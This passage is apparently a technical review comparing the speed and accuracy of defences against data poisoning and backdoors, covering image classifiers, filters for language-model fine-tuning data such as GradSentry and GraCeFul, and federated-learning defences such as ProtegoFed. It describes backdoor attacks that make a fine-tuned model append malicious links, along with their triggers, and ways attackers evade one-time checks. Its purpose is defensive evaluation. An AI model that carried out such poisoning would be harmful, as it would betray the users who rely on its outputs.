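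| Distance from reconstructed class centres | 5,411 s | 300 s | 95 min |
| Self-influence | 5,411 s | 19,832 s | 7 hours |

The running time of spectral filtering, the method of Tran and colleagues, fits the prediction from operation counts. Training the network took 99.7% of that time, and the remaining steps took 15 seconds. The same detector could therefore reasonably appear very slow or very fast in different papers, depending on whether they include training time.

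Self-influence estimates how much an example affects the model's error on that same example. It is slow at both stages, taking about 0.4 seconds per image after training, and was still not very accurate. Zeng and colleagues used each method to select the 1,000 images it rated cleanest. For seven of twelve attacks, self-influence selected more poisoned images than a random choice would have.

The early-loss method belongs to a family of detectors that monitor training. A trigger is an easy pattern to learn, so the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) tends to fall quickly on backdoored images. The method flags images as suspicious if their loss is low in the first five passes through the data. If the defender was going to train on the data anyway, collecting most of this evidence takes no extra computation.

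The same rule fails badly on mislabelled images, because their loss stays high. Zeng and colleagues gave 20% of the images random wrong labels. Of the 1,000 images the method selected as clean, about 900 were mislabelled, 4.5 times as many as in a random selection.

Lin and colleagues tested a detector based on anti-backdoor learning, which also uses training losses. On balanced data, it found 86.4% of BadNets images, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. Recall fell to 23.6% when one class was twice the size of the others. For Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves labels correct, recall was 1.8% even on balanced data. Loss monitors are quick, but they seem to work only for attacks that the network learns unusually fast. They also need several passes over the same examples, so they don't suit models that train on each batch only once.

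### Looking for clean data instead

Many defences, including Lin and colleagues' detector, need some data known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues showed how sensitive such defences can be to mistakes in that data. A detector that examines image frequencies caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of those 100 was poisoned.

The noise-based detector should be less fragile. One poisoned calibration image with a very low score would only move the threshold from the sixth-lowest clean score to the fifth-lowest. Six such images could lower the threshold into the range of poisoned images' scores, and recall would probably fall sharply.

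Meta-Sift is meant to supply the clean data. It searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. The errors should be large if the first part is clean and the second poisoned, because the poisoned images have features or labels absent from the model's training data. Trying every split is impossible, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

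The procedure has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for one pass over the data, with every image weighted equally.
2. Make a second pass in small batches. For each batch, take a trial training step, adjust a small network that turns an image's loss into a weight, and then take the real step with the new weights.
3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds to obtain five "sifters", each consisting of a classifier and a weighting network.
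4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, and have each sifter weight a different altered copy of the dataset.
5. Average the weights and keep the highest-weighted images in each class.

Steps 1 to 3 are the training stage, and the other two identify the clean images. Each sifter takes about 100 seconds because it needs only two passes over the data, so five take about 500 seconds. The sifters are independent, so a defender with five GPUs could run them at the same time.

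The method was about 50 times faster than self-influence and 11 times faster than spectral filtering, but slower than the loss and pixel-distance methods, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude faster than existing ones. Its main advantage was accuracy. When selecting 1,000 images, it picked no poisoned ones in any of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, which no other method achieved consistently.

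More computing time yields a larger clean subset, up to a point. In a test with a BadNets backdoor, one sifter could select 1,550 images before including a poisoned one. Three sifters could select 2,740, five 5,170, and ten 5,330. Going from five sifters to ten doubled the time from 500 to 1,000 seconds but added only 160 images.

Zeng and colleagues consider about 5% of a dataset a safe amount to select across different attacks. This is too little to train a good model on, so Meta-Sift cannot replace a filter that removes poison and keeps the rest. It also needs a lot of memory because it holds several altered copies of the dataset and several sifters.

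Zeng and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into groups of ten. Each group took 600 seconds to process, so running all 100 in sequence would take almost 17 hours.

A defender without trusted images could take the 100 calibration images for the noise-based detector from Meta-Sift's output. But Meta-Sift tends to select images that keep high weights when altered, and these may also have unusually stable predictions. Calibrating on them could set the threshold too low and reduce recall.

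### A feature extractor trained in advance

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) trains a feature extractor once on CIFAR-100, a separate set of photographs in 100 classes, so that images of the same class have similar features. The defender then compares each suspect image with a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, without any training on the suspect data.

The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

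ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of image i and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ, learned along with the extractor, controls how much the most similar images dominate the average. The detector removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

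Training the extractor took about 30 minutes. Checking 50,000 images took four minutes, or 4.8 milliseconds per image (208 images a second). Training adds 36 milliseconds per image if the defender uses the extractor for only one dataset, but less than two milliseconds if they use it for 20 datasets of that size.

Han and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. At each of three strengths, the detector found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed 769 to 995 images, under 2% of the data. About 270 to 510 of these were clean, so the false positive rate was 1% or less.

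The results were weaker in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, the detector found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. An extractor not trained on the suspect data seems to miss some of the features that distinguish poisoned images.

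The four minutes do not include the time needed to verify the 22 images. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert inspecting images at random has to check 200 on average to find two poisoned ones. At a minute each, this takes more than three hours, even if the expert recognises every poisoned image.

People are usually much worse than that at spotting clean-label poison. Zeng and colleagues had 48 annotators from data-labelling companies inspect images from 16 attacks. When the labels were correct and only the images had changed, the annotators missed more than 86% of the poison. An expert with that miss rate would need to inspect over 1,400 images to find two poisoned ones, which would take about 24 hours. A defender who has investigated an attack may already have the examples, and Han and colleagues mention incident response as one source.

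With two clean examples from each class, the detector discarded about 200 clean images, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues chose the examples at random.

### Recall and attack success can diverge

Han and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour filter that compares labels. In one test of gradient matching, an attack in which poisoned images steer training towards the attacker's goal, the filter found only 39 of 500 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 95% to 10%.

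The filter may have caught the few images that mattered most, but less effective training in the filtered runs might also explain part of the fall in attack success. The undefended model was 94.9% accurate on clean test images, while every model trained on filtered data for this attack was between 88% and 91.3% accurate. Discarding under 2% of the images should not lower accuracy by four or five percentage points. Attack success alone is therefore not enough to infer a filter's recall.

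### Three filters for language-model data

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, such as questions with answers. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters for fine-tuning data on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The poisoning attacks made the model end its answers with an invitation to click a malicious link.

CUBE, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2022, runs each example through the model, compresses the model's internal features to a few dimensions, and applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. It treats the main group as clean and discards the others.

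GraCeFul, which Wu, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses gradients instead. For each example, it computes the gradient of the model's final layer, which scores every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. It then writes the gradient as a sum of waves using a discrete cosine transform and compresses the result with PCA. Hierarchical clustering merges similar examples until two groups remain, and the filter discards the smaller one.

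GradSentry computes the same kind of gradient but doesn't compare it with those of other examples. To save time, it keeps only the first eighth of the gradient matrix's rows and columns. It then finds the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strong the gradient is along each of its main directions. The score is their normalised entropy:

pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

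The entropy H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Four equal directions, with the other 12 at zero, would give 0.5, and about seven would give 0.7. The filter discards examples with high entropy.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a clean example reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient has a few strong directions. A poisoned example has to both preserve normal behaviour and link the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads the gradient out.

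Answer length may also be part of the explanation. The final layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. If fine-tuning computes the loss only on the answer, as is common, a three-token answer cannot score above log 3 / log 16, or 0.40. All the attacks lengthened the answer with the same phrase, so these tests cannot separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the extra words. An attack that replaced one short answer with another might be harder to detect.

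### Speed and accuracy on WebQA

WebQA, with 3,401 training questions, was the hardest of the four datasets for GradSentry. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of it, or about 340 examples. In the BadNets version of the attack, the trigger is a rare token in the question, such as "cf".

The results include the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and R is recall. Readers can work out from these figures how many clean examples each filter discarded.

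| Filter | Time | Recall | F1 | Poison missed | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 257 s | 100% | 52.3% | 0 | about 620 |
| GraCeFul | 194 s | 88.5% | 93.9% | 39 | 0 |
| GradSentry | 99 s | 100% | 71.5% | 0 | about 271 |

GradSentry was the fastest and caught every poisoned example, but it discarded almost 9% of the clean ones. GraCeFul took twice as long and discarded no clean examples, but it missed 39 poisoned ones. CUBE was the slowest and discarded about a fifth of the clean examples, so it had no advantage over GradSentry on this test.

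Neither error made much difference to the final model. The attack success rate was 84.6% without a filter and zero with any of the three filters, so the 39 examples that GraCeFul missed were too few to plant the backdoor. Accuracy on clean questions was 39.7% with GradSentry and 39.4% both with GraCeFul and without a filter. The missed examples could matter in a more efficient attack, and the wrongly discarded ones might matter in a dataset with rarer kinds of question.

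Small differences in accuracy probably mean little here. In one test on FreebaseQA, another of the datasets, GraCeFul separated clean from poisoned data perfectly, and GradSentry did so almost perfectly. The models therefore trained on nearly identical data, yet their accuracy was 54.6% with GraCeFul and 62.4% with GradSentry. Variation between training runs seems to explain more of this gap than the choice of filter.

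On the three larger datasets, with 5,000 examples each, GradSentry again found all the poisoned examples, and its F1 was at least 97%. It took 145 to 209 seconds, compared with 262 to 584 for GraCeFul and 369 to 964 for CUBE.

GradSentry and GraCeFul share the slowest step, computing a gradient for each example. On WebQA, GraCeFul's extra 95 seconds presumably went mainly on compression and clustering. This extra time should grow faster than the dataset, because clustering compares pairs of examples, so GradSentry's lead should widen on larger datasets. GradSentry also stores only one number per example, whereas GraCeFul may have to hold all the reduced gradients at once. For Llama-2-7B, each reduced gradient has about two million numbers, so 5,000 gradients would take up about 41 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

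On WebQA data containing no poison, GraCeFul discarded 47.5% of the examples (about 1,600), while GradSentry discarded 10.6% (about 360). GraCeFul always divides the data into two groups and discards the smaller one, so it removes examples even when none are poisoned. Because defenders seldom know whether an attack has taken place, this result may matter more in practice than GraCeFul's perfect precision at 10% poison.

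### A threshold that needs the whole dataset

GradSentry scores each example separately, but it needs all the scores to set the threshold for discarding examples. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores. If the curve has two clear peaks, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones, the threshold is the lowest point between them. If there are no clear peaks, because the dataset is small or contains no poison, GradSentry uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

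This final step takes almost no time on a fixed dataset. On a stream, waiting for the scores it needs makes the latency longer than the processing time per example. Scoring a WebQA example takes about 29 milliseconds, but if examples arrive at 10 a second, collecting 3,401 scores takes nearly six minutes.

The operator could avoid the wait by using a threshold of 0.7 from the start, but the best value was about 0.75 on three of the datasets and 0.82 on WebQA. It also varied between models, from around 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral to around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. A fixed threshold of 0.7 discards more clean data than necessary when the best value is well above it, and leaves little margin before poison starts to get through when the best value is close to it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no single value suits every model.

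A threshold based on recent scores would be a sensible compromise, and storing 5,000 scores takes only about 20 kilobytes. It would work best when the stream changes slowly and contains enough poisoned examples to form a second peak in the scores. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only about five of 5,000 examples are poisoned, so the filter would probably have to fall back on a threshold of 0.7.

GradSentry kept its perfect recall when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. At rates of 5% or less, its average F1 was 82.4%, well above that of the two clustering filters. The clustering filters could not run on very small datasets. This supports scoring examples individually when batches are small, even if the threshold has to come from older data.

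### Comparing times across papers

The four papers used different GPUs, and their methods require different amounts of trusted data.

| Method | GPU | Data checked | Setup | Checking | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | A100 | 50,000 images | 9.6 min | 13.5 min | 100 clean |
| Meta-Sift | RTX 2080 Ti | 50,000 images | none | 8.3 min | none |
| SAGE | RTX A5000 | 50,000 images | 30 min, reusable | 4 min | 20 clean, 2 poisoned |
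| GradSentry | H800 | 3,401 questions | none | 1.7 min | none |

Hardware and software alone can change measured times severalfold. Lin and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 using the A100, and each pass over the data took about 6 seconds. Zeng and colleagues trained the same network on the same dataset using the RTX 2080 Ti, where each pass took 27 seconds if they made the 200 passes they list for it. Meta-Sift's 8.3 minutes might therefore be only two minutes on the newer machine. Lin and colleagues also timed their scoring on an RTX 4090, where it took 28 milliseconds per image instead of 16.

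Comparisons within a paper avoid this problem, but in all of these papers the people who ran the tests were also proposing one of the methods, so they had more reason to tune their own detector than its rivals. This is less of a concern for GraCeFul, because two of its authors also worked on GradSentry. Lin and colleagues compared their detector with 12 others on accuracy but did not time the others, so their results cannot show whether the additional accuracy requires more time.

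Authors may also test a rival method on a task it was not designed for. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift as a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, which removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to find clean images at the top of the ranking. A method can do that perfectly even if most of the poisoned images are in the middle of the ranking, where this filter would miss them.

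Papers also differ in what they count as setup. Zhao and colleagues say CUBE trains a small encoder before clustering, but their formula for its running time includes only forward passes, compression and clustering. Single timings can also be unreliable. GraCeFul took 306, 337, 476 and 584 seconds on four versions of the same 5,000 CoQA examples that differed only in the attack, while GradSentry's times stayed between 174 and 209 seconds.

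Accuracy results for the same detector can also conflict. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups by its network features and flags the smaller group. Lin and colleagues found that it caught 9.3% of the poisoned images in a Narcissus attack on balanced CIFAR-10. When Han and colleagues tested it against the same attack on the same dataset, the attack success rate fell from 91% to 4%. The poisoning rate or the network may explain the difference.

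## Experiments with checks before local training

In the timed comparisons above, one machine held the whole dataset. In federated learning, each client has to check its own examples, because the server never sees them. Unless a client can prove how it collected its data, the server must also trust the result the client reports.

A client usually has less computing power than a data centre. Li and colleagues point out that clients can exaggerate their resources to be selected, so a client may have less than it claimed. A client also has only its own examples, and in a small sample the poisoned ones may be too few to form a recognisable group. It also can't compare its data with other clients' data to check whether a pattern is normal, so if most of its examples carry the same trigger, the clean ones will look like the outliers.

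### A central filter on divided data

The experiments in *ProtegoFed* concern organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model on questions and answers collected from users. The organisations are honest, but some users plant backdoored examples. As in the GradSentry tests, the backdoor adds a malicious link to the model's answers.

The first test used GraCeFul, the filter that clusters gradients and discards the smaller group. The researchers divided WebQA's 3,401 questions evenly among ten clients and poisoned 10% of each client's data. Each client filtered its own set of about 340 questions. The AddSent attack uses a whole sentence as its trigger instead of a rare token. Recall and F1 determine how many of the 3,061 clean questions the filter discarded.

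| Model and attack | Recall | Clean questions discarded | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BadNets | 48.8% | about 1,060 | 99.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama, AddSent | 47.4% | about 980 | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| Vicuna, BadNets | 65.9% | about 400 | 95.9% | 40.5% |
| Vicuna, AddSent | 79.1% | about 160 | 91.2% | 22.0% |

When Zhao and colleagues ran GraCeFul on the undivided dataset, it caught 88.5% of the BadNets poison and discarded no clean data. On divided data with Llama, it discarded over a third of the clean questions and missed half the poison. It caught 166 poisoned questions, while a random selection of the same size would have caught about 120.

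Dividing the data does not always do this much damage. In the paper's main tests, the researchers split each of four datasets among 25 clients and ran four attacks on each dataset. On FreebaseQA, where each client had 200 questions, GraCeFul still caught all the poison. CUBE, which clusters a model's internal features, caught none in any of the 16 tests. The researchers say this is partly because CUBE trains its own feature extractor on each client's data, and 136 to 200 examples are too few for that.

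### How clients can correct each other

ProtegoFed also clusters gradients, but it gives each client some information about the others. It runs once, before the first round of training:

1. The server sends out the starting model. Each client computes a gradient for each of its examples, but only for one small matrix in the model's last layer.
2. The client applies a discrete cosine transform to the gradients, compresses them to two dimensions with UMAP (a method that keeps similar items close together), and clusters them.
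3. It averages the uncompressed features of its largest cluster and sends this centre to the server.
4. The server clusters the centres from all clients, averages the largest group, and sends the resulting global centre back.
5. Each client adds the global centre to its data as if it were one more example, clusters again, and keeps only the cluster that contains it.

The small matrix belongs to a LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights that clients train while the rest of the model stays fixed. Its gradient has 16,384 numbers, compared with 131 million for the final layer that GraCeFul uses. When ProtegoFed used the final layer's gradient instead, recall on WebQA fell from 100% to 76.3%, probably because there were too few examples for so many dimensions. Recall was only 28.0% with the gradient of the same matrix in the first layer.

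Each centre takes about 66 kilobytes at four bytes per number. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct an example from its gradient, but a centre does not correspond to any real example.

In step 2, the client tries two clustering algorithms and uses the one with the higher silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. If both scores are low, the client treats all its data as clean, whereas GraCeFul discards a group even when nothing is poisoned. When all the data was clean, ProtegoFed lowered the final model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the four datasets.

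### Recall when poison is spread unevenly

In the 16 main tests, 10% of each client's data was poisoned. ProtegoFed's recall was 100% in 14 of them and 99.4% in another. The lowest was 92.0%, for an attack on WebQA that splits its trigger between the instruction and the question. In that test, the clients missed 26 of 325 poisoned questions and discarded about 100 clean ones. The attack success rate after training was zero in all 16 tests.

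The global centre matters most when some clients hold far more poisoned data than others. In one set of tests, the researchers drew each client's poisoning rate from a very uneven distribution, so that poisoned data outnumbered clean data on some clients. Clients found nearly all the poisoned data with the global centre, but only about half without it.

In a more extreme test, 40% of clients had data that was 10% poisoned, and two other groups, each with 30% of clients, had data that was 70% poisoned. When the clients clustered their data on their own, they found only 11.1% of the poison, because most of them mistook it for normal data. The global centre raised recall to 98.8%.

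This worked because the two heavily poisoned groups had different triggers and target outputs, so their centres formed separate clusters on the server and the clean cluster was still the largest. If a single attacker had poisoned both groups in the same way, the poisoned cluster would probably have been the largest, and the server would then have instructed every client to keep the poisoned data. The method works only if clean data dominates on more clients than any one attack does.

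### A check that takes as long as a round of training

The first clustering took 12.43 seconds, the server's clustering 0.07 seconds and the final revision 0.39 seconds, for a total of 12.89 seconds. This was about 1% of the time for 100 rounds of training, or about as long as one round, as expected for a detector that uses per-example gradients. Training was slightly faster overall with the check than without it, because clients had fewer examples left to train on.

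The paper does not specify the hardware, and the 12.43 seconds could be the time for one client or for all 25 in turn. That is 91 milliseconds per question if it covers one client with 136 questions, or less than four milliseconds if it covers all 3,401 questions. The first seems more likely, since GradSentry took 29 milliseconds per question on a fast data-centre GPU.

The correction takes under half a second to compute, but the server has to collect the centres before it can send anything back, so the slowest client can delay the rest. Network delays add to this time, and the three timings presumably exclude them. The clients in these tests are organisations that can fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model, so the results provide little evidence about phones or sensors.

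### What happens when new data arrive

The overhead is 1% only because the check runs once. If clients repeated the full check before every round, training would take about twice as long.

Checking only the new examples would be much faster. A client with ten new questions would need about 0.9 seconds to compute their gradients, at 91 milliseconds each, and perhaps 0.4 seconds to cluster again. Ten questions are too few to cluster alone, so the client would have to store the features of its old examples, which take up about nine megabytes for 136 questions.

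The gradients would also have to come from the starting model, because the global centre describes how examples affect that model and gradients change as training proceeds. The client could not reuse the gradients it computes during training, so the check would remain extra work in every round. The centre would also become outdated as users asked about new subjects, and all the clients would have to send new centres to replace it.

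*ProtegoFed* also covers new clients that join after training has started. They use the existing global centre, and the paper reports extra times of 0.07 and 0.39 seconds. These times cannot include computing the gradients for the new clients' data, which is much of the work. The paper gives no recall for these clients, so the accuracy of an old centre on new data is untested.

An attacker can exploit a check that runs only once. Li and colleagues describe an "on-off" attack, in which a malicious client behaves well until the defence classifies it as trusted, then flips labels. A user who supplies data to an honest client could similarly send clean examples until the check is over.

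### Clients that do not cooperate

The method assumes that clients want to remove the poison, but a malicious client can skip the filtering and send a false centre. The researchers tested this with up to 40% of clients colluding. These clients sent the average of their poisoned features as their centre, and honest clients still found at least 99.5% of the poison in their own data.

This protects the honest clients' data, but not necessarily the shared model. When 40% of clients were malicious, their updates still planted the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 40.3%. Adding FreqFed, a server-side filter on updates, reduced the rate to zero. FreqFed alone left it at about 98%, because the honest clients were also training on poisoned data.

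The researchers also tried one attack designed to evade the filter, in which the same trigger leads to four different outputs. The filter's recall fell to 62%, but the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a filter.

### Repeating the check in every round

Wehbi and colleagues criticise one-time filters. In SCRUB-FL, they run two detectors on each client in every round. The first uses spectral signatures and flags examples that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above their class average. The second uses activation clustering. An example counts as suspicious if either detector flags it.

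These rules probably flag many clean examples. If the scores of clean data followed a normal distribution, the first detector would flag about 7% of clean examples. The second always flags the smaller of two groups, even in a class without poison. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 100 clients shared 50,000 images unevenly, so a client had about 500 images on average and sometimes very few of a given class. The paper does not report recall or false positive rates for the detectors.

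False alarms matter less than usual because SCRUB-FL does not discard the flagged examples. The detectors run after the local model update, so the poison has already affected that update. Each client then trains a small generator, a network that produces imitations of the suspicious images, and sends it to the server with its update. The server averages the generators. After all training ends, it uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 artificial images and trains the model to favor no class when classifying them. This is meant to erase the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

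The attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 3.9% on a set of traffic signs. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four to five percentage points. The server needs 500 clean images for the final step, and in these experiments they came from the test set, which may slightly inflate the accuracy figures.

Wehbi and colleagues give only formulas for the running time, which grows in proportion to the number of clients and training passes, but the number of passes allows a rough estimate. Clients train on their data ten times per round, with a forward and a backward pass each time. Extracting features for the detectors takes a single forward pass, or about 3% of that work. The generator probably takes far more time than feature extraction, because it makes 20 passes over the flagged images. If a quarter of the data were flagged, the generator would process as many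 images as in five passes over the whole dataset.

SCRUB-FL therefore repeats its detection with moderate overhead but removes the backdoor only at the end of training, after 200 or 300 rounds. Training doesn't end for a model that learns continuously, so the server would have to repeat the erasure at intervals, and anyone using the model between erasures could be using a backdoored one.

### Judging updates instead of examples

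A defence can also inspect clients' updates after training instead of their examples beforehand. Clients then don't have to do the checking, and the number of items to inspect depends on the number of clients, not the number of examples. The server also receives the updates from all clients together, which no single client does.

However, an update mixes the effects of all the examples behind it. In the 25-client WebQA tests, each client's update came from training on 13 poisoned questions and 123 clean ones. The server can reject the update or give it less weight, but it cannot remove the effects of the 13 poisoned questions alone. Rejecting it also wastes the time the client spent on training.

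Comparing updates is least useful when every client holds some poison, because no update then stands out. *ProtegoFed* tests five server-side defences in this situation. On WebQA, the BadNets attack succeeded 98.1% of the time without a defence and between 89.7% and 98.2% of the time with one. All five defences reduced the success rate of one attack, which rewrites questions from the NQ dataset in a biblical style, from 99% to about 20% or less. In most of the other tests, at least four of the five left the attack largely intact.

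In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), clients inspect updates themselves, so no one has to trust a central server. Each client trains a network on a public dataset and records 45 summary statistics of the gradients, such as averages, ranges and skewness. It repeats this to simulate other clients, then fits an isolation forest to the results. An isolation forest splits data at random and treats points separated after few splits as anomalies. The clients vote on whose forest to use as the "judge", then test every update with it. An update needs more than half the votes to count.

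The test task was to tell cats from dogs. A quarter of the clients were malicious and had poisoned 35% of their data by relabelling dogs as cats. From the sixth pass over the data, the judge caught about 95–100% of the malicious updates, but F1 stayed at around 70–75%. With 100 clients, this means the judge rejected about 24 of the 25 malicious updates and roughly 18 of the 75 honest ones. The shared model was still more than 98% accurate, perhaps because many clients held the same or similar images. Rejecting a quarter of honest clients would do more harm if each had unique data.

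The time needed to create a judge grows in proportion to the number of clients. Carney and colleagues found that training the network takes most of this time and the isolation forest takes little. Because every client creates its own judge, the total work across the federation grows with the square of the number of clients.

Testing the updates may take even more computation. If 100 clients each test 100 updates on about 480 public images, one round requires about 4.8 million image computations, compared with 80,000 for training, since each client has 800 images. Carney and colleagues suggest future work in which small groups of clients test the updates for the rest.

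### How long server-side checks take

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 defences that act on updates in *SoK*, using 15 attacks. They timed each defence on MNIST digits with LeNet-5, a very small network, and reported each time as a multiple of the time plain averaging takes. The attack success rates below are averages over seven attacks that involve poisoned data, under several training conditions.

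| Defence | Time compared with averaging | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 15 to 53 | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Bulyan | 15 to 53 | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Median | 15 to 53 | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Auror | 194 | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| DnC | 735 | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FoolsGold | 1,634 | 47.9% | failed to run |

Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, and Bulyan combines this with a kind of trimmed average. Both were faster than Auror, DnC and FoolsGold, and better at stopping the attacks. DnC scores updates along their direction of greatest variance, much as spectral signatures do with training examples. FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. Looking for these patterns took longer but did not generally improve accuracy.

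The multiples are relative to averaging, which takes little computation. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters, so averaging 50 updates takes about three million additions. If that takes a millisecond, FoolsGold needs 1.6 seconds per round, much less than many clients would need to check their data. Another defence, DeepSight, is listed at 1,710,000 times the averaging time, but this is about a thousand times the next highest figure and may be an error.

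The ratios will also change with the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of updates, so with 50 clients it takes about 25 times as much arithmetic as averaging, which is in line with the measured range. With 1,000 clients it would take about 500 times as much.

Krum is fast, but it lowers accuracy because it keeps one update and discards the rest. When clients held different mixtures of CIFAR-10 classes, the model's average accuracy under these attacks was 10 to 14 percentage points lower with Krum than with plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for clients whose data differ this much. A filter that removes individual examples should reduce accuracy less, since every client still contributes.

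### Devices that are seldom available

Some server-side checks build up a history of each client and look for suspicious changes, which takes many rounds if devices are often switched off or out of reach. In *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) calculate that a device that takes part in each round with probability q takes part in qT of T rounds on average. At q = 0.2, the average is four rounds out of 20, and after those 20 rounds a detector that needs five observations of each device cannot yet judge 63% of devices.

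Reliable detection may take more than five rounds. Suppose poisoning shifts a device's updates by one standard deviation in a known direction. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection needs eight observations, or about 40 rounds at q = 0.2. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many observations.

Their alternative, Multi-Model Rotation, needs no histories. The server trains several copies of the model, each with a different random selection of devices, and compares the copies. If malicious devices shift their updates by b, the expected squared distance between two copies after one round is

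(2η²/n) [p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p·Vₘ + (1 − p)·Vₕ]

where p is the share of malicious devices, n the number of updates per copy, η the step size, and Vₘ and Vₕ the variance of malicious and honest updates. Poisoning adds the first term, because chance gives some copies more malicious devices than others. When a copy drifts unusually far from the rest, or its error on a set of test prompts jumps, the server looks for the devices that trained it.

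Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 devices on one workstation, with three copies of a small language model. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. When one device in five was available, Multi-Model Rotation scored about 0.75 to 0.9 against a backdoor, while Flanders, a method that uses histories, fell to about 0.55. Multi-Model Rotation usually flagged the attack in the same round, whereas Flanders took one to three rounds longer.

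Results were worse for other attacks. Against a slow drift, in which each malicious update is only slightly wrong, the AUC was between 0.3 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. In a separate test in which only 5% of devices were malicious, the server isolated suspicious copies in one of three runs with the slow drift and in none with the backdoor. The training data were also very simple, with ten ordinary sentence openings and three triggers.

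The devices do no extra work, which is an advantage when they have little computing power. On the server, Multi-Model Rotation used less time and memory than Flanders. Its total overhead was even lower than that of training with no defence, although it does more work, so the timings probably include differences unrelated to detection.

The formula also implies that the method would fail if every device had the same share of poisoned data, as in the main ProtegoFed tests. Every update would then shift in the same way, so p would effectively be 1 and the term p(1 − p)‖b‖² would be zero. All the copies would learn the backdoor, and comparing them would not reveal it.

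## Latency measured on devices and through remote models

The federated trials give little evidence of how long a check takes on a client's own hardware. Behfar and Mortier simulated their devices on a workstation. In *ProtegoFed*, the check took about as long as one round of training, but the paper does not specify the hardware used. A phone or wearable sensor can run a check itself or send its data to a larger remote model and wait for the reply.

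### Asking a remote model about sensor readings

*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* tests the remote option. Phones and fitness trackers recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from motion sensors, and an attacker can poison the training data by changing the activity labels. The check has four steps:

1. Cut the stream of readings into windows of 100 consecutive readings (500 for one dataset).
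2. Put the readings and the claimed activity into a prompt that tells a language model to act as an expert and reason step by step.
3. Send the prompt to the model over the internet.
4. If the reply calls the label poisoned, replace it with the activity the reply suggests. Otherwise, keep it.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the task and the readings. A one-shot prompt adds one example of each activity, and a few-shot prompt adds three.

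The researchers tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on three public datasets, MotionSense, HHAR and WISDM, each with six activities. They swapped every activity's label for each of the other five, which makes 30 combinations per dataset. The ranges in the table cover the three datasets. A repair is correct if the model replaced a flagged label with the true activity.

| Model | Recall, zero-shot | Correct repairs, zero-shot | Recall, few-shot | Correct repairs, few-shot |
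|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–97% | 13–28% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90–97% | 16–32% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 97–100% | 83–97% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing at random among the other five activities would give the right label 20% of the time. Without examples, GPT-3.5 and Gemini did little better than that, so they usually replaced one wrong label with another. One example of each activity raised recall to at least 97% and correct repairs to at least 93% for all three models.

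The perfect scores come from few tests. The zero-shot rates are consistent with one test per combination, and a model with a true recall of 90% would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, GPT-4 has a perfect one-shot repair score on MotionSense, but the detailed results include a case where it relabelled climbing stairs as walking.

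More seriously, every test example was poisoned, so the test could not measure the false positive rate, which matters most when poison is rare. A model that labeled every example poisoned would also have 100% recall. The models tested are several generations old, so newer ones may do better on both measures.

### Waiting for the window and for the reply

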